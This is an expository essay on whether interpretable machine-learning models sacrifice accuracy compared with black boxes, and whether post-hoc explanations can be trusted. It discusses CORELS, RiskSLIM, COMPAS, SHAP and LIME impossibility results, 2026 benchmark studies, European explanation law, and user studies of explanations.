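Checking every possible list would take far too long, even for a fairly small dataset, so CORELS uses theorems that exclude large groups of lists at once. For example, once the program has found a list with a total of 0.37, it can skip every list of 37 rules or more, because the rules alone would add at least 0.37 to the total.

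On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if one of these rules applies:

1. The person is male and 18 to 20 years old.
2. The person is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three prior offences.
3. The person has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest in all other cases. Anyone can see how it works and object to it. The first rule, for instance, predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has no prior offences.

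Rudin compares this list with COMPAS, a private company's risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and courts pay to license it. She reports that the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data.

This comparison is a good argument against paying for COMPAS, but only a weak test of DARPA's graph. Experts designed COMPAS rather than producing it with a standard learning algorithm. Rudin adds that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if the company published it, so it is a black box because it is secret, not because it is too complicated. The comparison therefore cannot show how accurate a complicated learned model would be.

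Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning and readable models predicted re-arrest about equally well, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending. This may be because criminal records contain limited information about who will be arrested again, so every method soon reaches the same limit on accuracy.

A 2018 contest on credit risk, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, gave some evidence on whether explainable models are less accurate. The organisers, led by the credit-scoring company FICO, told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it, which shows that they had not expected a readable model to compete. Rudin and her colleagues entered a readable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that readable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data, though she had a stake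 in that result.

### Paying in time instead of accuracy

Readable models can also take a lot of work to make. Doctors have long used scoring systems, in which they add up a few points to estimate a risk. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build one by adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers. An algorithm called RiskSLIM helped him. Like CORELS, it balances accuracy against size, and it allows only whole-number points from −10 to 10.

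One RiskSLIM model predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. It has five terms. Being 18 to 24 years old on release adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and the other three terms add points for previous arrests. For a total of s points, the risks in Rudin's table match the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s)).

A person with no prior arrests therefore has an estimated risk of 50.0% if released at 20, 26.9% at 30 and 11.9% at 45. The arithmetic is easy, but finding the best points is computationally hard, and someone who knows the field has to decide which inputs and restrictions make sense. If the data are clean and complete, it is much easier to train a black box than to build such a model. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, but acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

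### Many good models for the same data

Rudin also offers a reason why accurate readable models might exist in so many fields. Suppose the best model anyone has found for a set of loan applications is right about 700 of 1,000 cases. Many others will probably be right about 690 or 695, and will make some of their mistakes on different applicants. She calls the models that come close enough to the best one the Rashomon set. If L(f) is the error rate of model f, L* is the lowest error rate found and ε is the difference one is willing to accept, the set is

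{f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}.

Rudin argues that a finite dataset leaves some uncertainty about the best way to predict, so many models with different predictions can be almost equally accurate. If this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes some that a simpler model can approximate well, and the simpler model may then be almost as accurate too. As evidence that such sets are often large, she points out that very different algorithms frequently perform about equally well on the same data.

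The weak step in Rudin's argument is the inference that a large set of similarly accurate models includes one a person can understand. Training the same large network from eight random starting points can give eight models of similar accuracy, none of which a person can follow. A set could contain millions of such networks without including a short list of rules. Rudin writes only that a large set "probably" contains simpler models, and she presents the argument as a theory that may or may not hold. Even if a readable model exists, it may be hard to find.

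Whether explainability reduces accuracy also depends on ε, the difference in accuracy that is treated as negligible. If ε is 0.01, a readable model that classifies 690 of the 1,000 loan applications correctly counts as equal to one that classifies 700 correctly. The difference may still matter to a lender who loses money on each of the ten extra mistakes.

The argument that a simple model can do almost as well as the best one seems strongest where data are scarce or outcomes depend on things nobody recorded, as with re-arrest or loan defaults. There is less reason to expect this with a very large collection of reliably labeled photographs, because it leaves less uncertainty.

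### Comparisons from 2026

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, suggests that readers may find it "absolutely magical" that simple but accurate models exist for so many real datasets. Two studies from 2026 give a better idea of when this is true. In both, a type of additive model did well. An additive model has the form

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the prediction. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves in many small steps and can add terms for selected pairs of inputs. A user can look at each curve and read off what it contributes to a prediction.

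*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. Nine predicted a number and seven answered a yes-or-no question, with four counted in both groups. The study included no black-box methods, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model over a black box. It does show how much accuracy depends on which readable model someone chooses.

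On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, EBM ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, was close behind, and plain linear models were among the weakest. Comparing a deep network with linear regression could therefore greatly exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, EBM had a slight lead, but most methods performed too similarly to rank clearly.

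Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which of two methods would do better on a dataset, using properties such as its size and how close its patterns were to straight lines. This worked when the methods had to predict numbers but mostly failed when they had to answer yes-or-no questions. For those questions, a developer has to train several models and compare them.

The experiments showed trade-offs within families of models. Adding squares and products of the inputs to a linear model often made it more accurate, but also much longer. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree produced far smaller trees than the ordinary method, but they were slightly less accurate and took up to about 100 times as long to train. Symbolic regression performed relatively worse on larger datasets, probably because it strongly favors short formulas and so missed finer patterns.

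Billa and colleagues did not rank different kinds of model by readability, because they knew of no objective way to do so. This matters for EBM because each of its curves has a clear meaning, but a person would struggle to work through dozens of curves and pair terms for one prediction. Lipton distinguishes between whether a model's parts are meaningful and whether a person could do the whole calculation in reasonable time. EBM meets the first criterion more easily than the second, while the three rules for predicting re-arrest meet both.

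Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, included black-box models. The study used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack, about 5.7% of them. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random person who has had a heart attack higher than a random person who has not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

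The reported AUC of earlier models built on this survey was often about 0.89. But two of their inputs were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, both of which a person may have had because of the heart attack. A model that uses them is partly inferring the heart attack from the medical care that followed it. The table shows the AUC for six of the ten models, with all 39 inputs and without those two.

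| Model | All inputs | Without the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost, another method that combines many trees | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL, a large pre-trained model for tables | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Without the two inputs, TabICL's advantage over EBM was 0.001, which means it would correctly order about ten more of every 10,000 random pairs of people. TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while EBM took a tenth of a second. The models also performed similarly when Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied them unchanged to the following year's survey.

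Removing two inputs changed the AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the largest difference between the models. This supports Rudin's view that the data often matter more than the algorithm. The result doesn't show that readable models help people find faults in the data, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose which inputs to remove before they trained the models.

EBM's readability also gave no measurable advantage in correcting a disparity between men and women. With a threshold meant to catch at least 85% of all cases, both EBM and XGBoost detected heart attacks at a rate about 13 percentage points lower in women than in men. Editing the EBM terms that involved sex and adjusting the model's baseline for each group cut the gap to about one point, as did using separate thresholds for men and women with XGBoost. The advantage of the EBM edits is that anyone can inspect them.

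The survey asked people to report their own diagnoses, so it missed undiagnosed and fatal heart attacks. The result also depends on what the survey recorded, and black-box models might do better with richer medical data, such as heart scans, where the useful patterns are not already in separate columns.

### When a readable form costs accuracy

In some tests, readable models were less accurate than black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer measured an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable additive model. Elhadri and colleagues' readable network scored slightly below XGBoost on most of their datasets, and simpler readable models did worse than the network on nearly all of them.

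*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of several inputs. Consider a program that predicts whether a bolt fits a nut of the same nominal size. It fits if both are metric or both are imperial. An additive model gives one score to the bolt's system and another to the nut's. It would need high totals for the two matching pairs and low totals for the two mismatched ones. But the totals of the matching pairs add up to

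2β₀ + f₁(metric) + f₁(imperial) + f₂(metric) + f₂(imperial),

and so do the totals of the mismatched pairs. Both matches therefore can't score higher than both mismatches, whatever curves the model learns.

EBM can solve this problem with a term for the pair. But if the outcome depends in a similar way on three or more inputs together, pair terms aren't enough, and terms for larger combinations soon become hard to read. How often this matters in practice is an empirical question. In the heart-attack survey, additive effects and a few pairs were evidently enough.

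For many tabular datasets, DARPA's ordering is also wrong, and the most accurate method is often not the one at the top of the graph. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, collections of decision trees trained by boosting, such as XGBoost, generally predict better than deep networks on these datasets. These collections are black boxes too, so this doesn't prove that a model can be readable without losing accuracy. Neural networks have the advantage when datasets are very large and individual features are poorly defined.

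### Photographs and text

A single pixel's brightness means almost nothing without its neighbours, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define for images. She suggests that models explain images as experts do, by pointing to parts of an image and saying why they matter.

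Her example is ProtoPNet, which she helped develop and which came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary networks. A later relative, OPAL, was reportedly more accurate than ordinary networks.

However, these models avoid a large loss of accuracy partly because everything before their final sum of similarities is still unreadable. They are evidence that making just the last step readable reduces accuracy only slightly, which is a much weaker claim than Rudin's about tables.

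Making more of the decision depend on something readable measurably reduced accuracy in two systems, and neither became fully readable. Kim and colleagues' driving network became less accurate when they made it concentrate on fewer regions of the picture, and so did Camburu and colleagues' language system when it had to choose its answer from a written explanation alone.

Language models are even further from the cases where Rudin's evidence is strong. Someone who doubts that credit scoring needs a black box can train an additive model on the same table and compare the results. No similar test is available for a program that answers questions in prose, because its input is not a table of meaningful features and its output is not a single number.

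Another approach is to build human knowledge into a network. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, favour hybrid models, in which developers use written rules from a field to guide or restrict what a network learns. They argue that such models could replace black boxes in some areas, but note that most working versions are proofs of concept or hard to obtain. The rules can make a network more predictable in the situations they cover, but in other situations the user still has an ordinary network.

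### When learning to explain improves the predictions

DARPA moved away from the idea of a simple trade-off between explainability and accuracy. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on the four years of research, the programme's managers and evaluator report evidence that explainability can improve performance. They reason that a system trained to explain its answers gets more information than one trained on the answers alone. For example, if a photograph labelled "woodpecker" comes with a sentence about the red spot on the bird's crown, the sentence indicates which feature is worth learning, and this may help the network recognise other woodpeckers.

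Gunning and colleagues caution that explainability may not always reduce accuracy. In experiments by Camburu and colleagues, training a network to write an explanation after choosing a label left its accuracy almost unchanged.

The finding that learning to write explanations can improve a network's predictions weakens the case for DARPA's graph. It doesn't support Rudin's alternative, though, because the extra training doesn't make the network's computation any easier to follow.

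## The argument against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions

Besides her argument about accuracy, Rudin argues that adding an explanation does not make a black box fit for decisions about people's liberty or health, because nobody can rely on the explanation to be faithful to the model. This objection matters even in fields where black boxes predict better.

### The fidelity argument

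By an explanation, Rudin means a surrogate model. Her argument has three premises:

1. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the black box. Nobody would then need the black box, because the explanation could make the predictions.
2. Any other explanation is wrong about the black box in some cases.
3. A user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot rely on the explanation.

She concludes that the user can't trust the black box either. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a defendant can't know whether his is one of them.

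Distrusting an explanation is not always a reason to distrust the black box. People can also trust a model because it has a long record of accurate predictions. Lipton points out that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. But a model with a good record can still have a dangerous flaw, as did the one that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Rudin's conclusion is strongest where people trust the model because of the explanation, for example when a judge accepts a risk score because the reasons given for it seem sound.

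In 2016, Lipton warned that developers who design explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading. He compared this to hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had found that crediting decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. In such cases, a plausible reason harms applicants by hiding the real one, which they could have challenged.

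The comparison also raises a difficulty for Rudin. Lipton notes that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another, so a judge's reasons may be post-hoc too. But a judge who gives a reason is expected to apply it to the next similar case, and a higher court can ask whether it justifies the decision. A surrogate model's explanation doesn't constrain the black box in this way, so the black box may treat the next similar defendant quite differently.

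Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, state the position more bluntly, writing that explanations can mislead, that "you can't trust them", and that an accurate interpretable model is nearly always available, even to replace a deep network. The argument depends heavily on such a model being available, because without one, someone who rejects every imperfect explanation has no explanation at all.

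### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

Rudin considers another problem more important than the wrong tenth. A surrogate can reproduce a black box's predictions while using completely different inputs.

Suppose a black box predicts a new arrest for everyone who has been arrested before, and uses no other information. It scores 500 people in group A, 400 of whom have a prior arrest, and 500 people in group B, 100 of whom do. The surrogate predicts a new arrest for everyone in group A and for nobody in group B.

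| | Prior arrest | No prior arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 people: both models predict arrest | 100 people: only the surrogate predicts arrest |
| Group B | 100 people: only the black box predicts arrest | 400 people: neither model predicts arrest |

The two models make the same prediction for 800 people, or 80%. But changing a person's group without changing their arrest record always changes the surrogate's prediction and never changes the black box's. The explanation "The model predicts an arrest because this person is in group A" is therefore false of the black box, even for the 400 people in group A for whom both models predict an arrest.

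A user can find the 200 disagreements by running the surrogate and the black box on the same people and comparing the results. The 800 agreements are more dangerous because the surrogate can give the wrong reason even when the predictions match. Higher agreement would not necessarily help. If everyone in group A had a prior arrest and nobody in group B did, the surrogate would agree with the black box on all 1,000 people and still give the wrong reason.

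This happens because agreement is measured only on people in the data, while the reason also implies something about a person outside the data who has the same record but is in the other group. A surrogate that matched the black box on every possible input, including such people, would have to ignore group. Rudin's first premise is correct in this sense.

Part of her remedy is to call most surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. The black box in the example predicts an arrest for 80% of group A and 20% of group B. This is worth knowing, but it is a mistake to add that the black box makes these predictions because of the group.

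An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two attention maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network would assign one label rather than the other. She criticises researchers for demonstrating their methods only on the correct label, because readers then don't see that the map for a wrong label looks just as convincing.

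### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

Rudin thinks that when ProPublica, an American news organisation, accused COMPAS of racial bias in *Machine Bias* (2016), it confused a surrogate with the original model. Its journalists fitted a regression to COMPAS scores, using race, age, criminal history and other facts about the defendants, and found that Black defendants still tended to get higher scores when the other facts were equal. Rudin argues that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear regression may misrepresent it, and that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history.

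For example, the regression sorted defendants into three age bands. If COMPAS gives higher scores to younger people within a band, and the black defendants in that band were younger on average, the regression would attribute an effect of age to race.

However, ProPublica's best-known finding was about errors, and its case did not depend mainly on the regression. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. This comparison requires no assumption about how COMPAS works, and the journalists themselves reported that race was not one of the 137 questions behind the scores.

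The invented example shows how ProPublica and Rudin could both be right. Suppose that, in both groups, half of the people with a prior arrest and a fifth of those without one are arrested again. In group A, the black box wrongly predicts an arrest for 200 of the 280 people who are not arrested again, or 71%. In group B, it does so for 50 of 370, or 14%. The black box produces this large disparity even though it does not use group membership.

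Predictions of arrest are also equally reliable for both groups, with half of them correct in each. The company behind COMPAS defended its scores on similar grounds. ProPublica's figures are therefore good evidence that the errors fell more heavily on black defendants, but not that COMPAS used race. Outsiders could not inspect the formula to find out whether it did, because the company kept it secret.

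Rudin has two further objections to COMPAS. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, but many judges may not know it is left out. Its many inputs also make typing errors more likely. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With the three inputs of the rule list that matched COMPAS's accuracy, the chance is about 3%.

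### Partial statements that are exactly true

Rudin's second premise applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. It doesn't apply to a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with $1000 less debt you would have qualified". To find one, a program looks for the input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where x is the actual application, f is the lender's decision and d measures how far apart two applications are. Anyone who can run the model can check the result by entering the new figures. The statement is about one applicant and one change, so it can be exactly true although it reveals very little of the model.

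Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is that there are usually several, and the lender doesn't know which would help. Suppose a lender approves a loan if

income − debt / 2 ≥ $40,000.

A lender approves applicants whose income minus half their debt is at least $40,000. An applicant with an income of $42,500 and a debt of $6,000 reaches only $39,500, so the lender refuses her. She would have qualified with $1,000 less debt or $500 more income. The change in income is smaller, but paying off debt may be easier for her than getting a raise, and the difficulty of either may change as she tries. These are good reasons not to treat a single counterfactual explanation as sufficient advice, but they don't make it unfaithful to the lender's rule.

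A true counterfactual can still mislead by omission. If the lender's model also added $500 to the total for members of a favoured group, the applicant would also have qualified had she belonged to that group. The lender could still send her only the statement about debt. She could see the discrimination in a published formula, but with a black box someone has to think of testing for it and get permission to run the model.

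Rudin accepts partial explanations when they come from a readable model. In one of her examples, a model refuses a loan if any rule on a list applies, such as the applicant having at least four bad past trades. The list might contain hundreds of rules, but the lender needs to show a refused applicant only one that applied, because that rule is enough to justify the refusal. A short explanation can therefore be faithful if it can be traced to the model's actual rule.

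For some purposes, 90% agreement is enough. A developer looking for faults can treat an explanation as a hint, test it quickly, and discard it if it is false. When LIME gave a high weight to the word "Posting", a developer could delete the word and run the classifier again. Rudin concedes that an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have exposed the problem with a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up the word "portable", which indicated the type of equipment. A defendant, however, usually can't test the reason he is given.

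### What attributions cannot settle

Many people use attribution methods to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class of these methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail completely at this task.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness (the attributions add up to the change in output) and linearity. Under linearity, if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

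One feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value be 1. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Consider two models:

- The first is f(x) = x, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1.

The attribution is 1 in both cases, but a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. An applicant who reads the positive attribution as advice to increase the feature would therefore be wrong about the second model. The gradient distinguishes the models, since it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

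Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any rule for deciding between two possible behaviours of a model near an input, such as rising and falling. The specificity of the rule is the probability that it correctly recognises the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second, each taken for the model where the rule does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

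Tossing a coin does equally well, giving 0.5 for both. The proof relies on the fact that a sufficiently flexible class of models includes one for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the input. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and still have the same attribution, because they also differ in another region that affects the comparison with the baseline.

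The theorem applies to neural networks, which are flexible enough, but not to linear models. It describes the worst case, so it doesn't prove that attributions mislead people about most networks that developers train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to a feature. On simple tabular data, the gradient and LIME could do better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, though the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, which few users would do.

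In practice, people may mistake a low attribution for proof that a feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. This inference is invalid in general. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. For example, one can test whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis by altering the watermark and checking whether the output changes.

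*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result. It shows that an attribution with one number per feature cannot represent even very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The paper presents this as the bleaker finding because one would expect simple functions to be easy to explain. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. This could help when features act together, but a group's score does not show what the model does with the features inside it.

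### Predictions rebuilt from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer took a more favourable view of post-hoc methods. In a September 2026 study, they rebuilt models' predictions from explanations by adding up one curve per feature.

The table shows how much of the variation in the black box's output the rebuilt predictor reproduced, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. It also shows how well each predictor ranked real outcomes, measured by AUC. Both results are averages over several datasets and four kinds of black box.

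| Predictor | Match to the black box (R²) | AUC on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcomes | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's argument. The black box was more accurate than the readable additive model, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP was almost as good as the additive model. An organisation could therefore keep the black box's accuracy and still give people explanations that convey nearly as much about the outcomes as a readable model would.

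The first column is less reassuring. The SHAP predictor lost only 0.022 in AUC, but it failed to reproduce about a fifth of the variation in the black box's output. A predictor can rank outcomes well without matching the model it is supposed to explain. The surrogate based on group A could do this too if people in group A were arrested more often. LIME's poor match was partly due to the scale of its curves. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve to fit the black box, LIME's score rose to 0.762.

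The additive model also did slightly better than the SHAP predictor, and a person can read it without worrying about faithfulness, because its curves are the model itself rather than an approximation of it. The black box adds 0.017 in AUC, or about 170 more correctly ordered pairs in every 10,000. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this advantage to combinations of features, which a sum of separate curves cannot convey. The explanations therefore leave out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate. A hospital may well want the extra accuracy anyway, but an explanation given to someone contesting a decision may omit what decided the case.

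Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test doesn't settle the dispute, which also depends on whether people can audit a decision, contest it or find out how to change it. They tested only tabular data, so the results don't extend to images or text.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Under Recital 71, part of the introductory text, the person should also be able to obtain an explanation.

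Lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that it did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the right appeared only in a recital, which is not binding, and that legislators had removed it from the binding articles. Selbst and Powles argued that Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, requires information meaningful enough for people to use their other rights. In 2018, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to help people without opening the black box, whatever the law required.

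The dispute left faithfulness largely unresolved. Lipton had asked how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". He thought a person could contest a decision only if the explanation made claims that could turn out to be false. Rudin also found it unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

She proposed regulating the choice of model instead. Her stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepted that the strict rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society.

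In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice settled much of the argument about Article 15 of the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result.

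This ruling does not fully support either side of the fidelity argument. A company cannot comply just by handing over a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step, so a complete and perfectly faithful account of a black box would fail the test. But the explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied", and a surrogate that uses different inputs does not. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A short rule list would probably satisfy the test too, because a person can read all of it. The Court did not set out a technical test of faithfulness.

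The judgment also requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. An authority could therefore examine a model like COMPAS even if the company never published it.

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a separate right to ask the organisation using an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision. An organisation might try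 to comply by describing how its staff used a score, without explaining how the model produced it.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed systems that Article 86 covers and to August 2028 for the others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement may not formally change its own starting date. But it applies only to systems that count as high-risk under the Act, so people may be unable to rely on it in practice until 2 December 2027.

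## What explanations did for the people who received them

The law can require a company to explain a decision, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the explanation does the recipient any good. DARPA planned such experiments from the start. Gunning and Aha list four things to measure:

- Satisfaction is how clear and useful users say the explanation is.
- The mental model is the user's understanding of the system, including its strengths and weaknesses and what it will do next.
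- Task performance is how well users make their own decisions with the system's help.
- Appropriate trust means relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

The programme's psychology team linked these measures. An explanation changes the user's mental model, the mental model affects how well the user does the task, and all this leads to trust that may or may not be appropriate.

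In DARPA's plan, people did the same task under four conditions:

1. The new system gave no explanations.
2. It explained every decision.
3. It gave partial explanations, with some features left out.
4. A state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself took its place.

The first two conditions use the same system, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanations. The third helps to show which part of an explanation matters. The fourth checks whether people would do better with a stronger system that explains nothing. They might if the explainable system predicts badly, even though its explanations may help a little.

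Researchers can easily measure users' satisfaction with an explanation by asking them, but satisfaction is a poor guide to its other effects. An explanation that mentions a woodpecker's red crown would satisfy most people even if the network had recognised the bird by the tree bark in the image.

Greater trust isn't necessarily an improvement either. Suppose a program recommends one of two answers in each of 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. The table shows hypothetical results for the program's users.

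| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that users follow | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that users follow | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

With explanations, users trust the program more and make just as many correct decisions, but they catch only four of its mistakes instead of eight. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow a wrong recommendation. If the program were right in 95 cases out of 100, the same change in behaviour would raise users' accuracy from 87.5% to about 91%. An explanation that merely persuades people can therefore look helpful when the program is much better at the task than they are.

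### What people want to know when they ask why

Many researchers relied on their own sense of what made a good explanation when designing them. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) thought this could lead to failure, because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other.

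His first finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some other event, which he calls the foil. He illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies small animals by the features in this table.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
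| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "fly". Someone who expected a beetle only needs to know that the animal has five eyes, because flies and beetles are otherwise the same in this table. Someone who expected a bee needs to know about the missing stinger and the number of wings, not the eyes. A heat map for the label "fly" would be the same for both people.

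Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer. The short paper *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that answering them requires understanding only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event.

Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, influenced by various cognitive biases. In his sample dialogue, a user asks why an animal is a spider instead of a beetle, and the program mentions the eight legs but not the eyes or wings, which also differ.

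His other two findings are that citing a probability or a statistical pattern usually explains less to people than citing a cause, and that an explanation is part of an exchange in which the explainer takes account of what the other person seems to believe. In the dialogue, the user asks how the program determined that there are eight legs, and it marks them on the picture. The user then asks why the animal couldn't be an octopus, and learns that the program only classifies arthropods.

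Most of this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. It is a good guide to what users will ask, but it doesn't show that they will make better decisions once they have an answer. A program that gives only the cause its user finds natural may also leave out the cause that mattered.

Philosophers disagree about whether all causal explanations are contrastive. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Ruben doubted it and thought older theories could deal with the ones that are. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations to developers, because explaining one case is simpler than explaining a whole model.

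A harder problem in practice is guessing the foil, the alternative answer that the program should contrast with its own. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that some methods take the nearest alternative in the model, such as the closest branch of a decision tree with a different label. It argues for using the answer the person would probably have reached, so that the explanation addresses the gap in their reasoning. It also distinguishes contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones, although the two are hard to tell apart when a lender can only approve or refuse.

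### A readable model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 crowd workers. In the first, 1,250 workers estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with the help of a linear model.

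All the workers saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also saw a model's prediction, which was the same for each group, and a fifth group had no model. Only the display of the model varied. It showed a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and workers saw either the model's weights or a black box. Any difference between these four groups must therefore come from the display. The experiment also avoids the dispute about whether explanations are faithful to the model, because the weights on the screen were the model itself.

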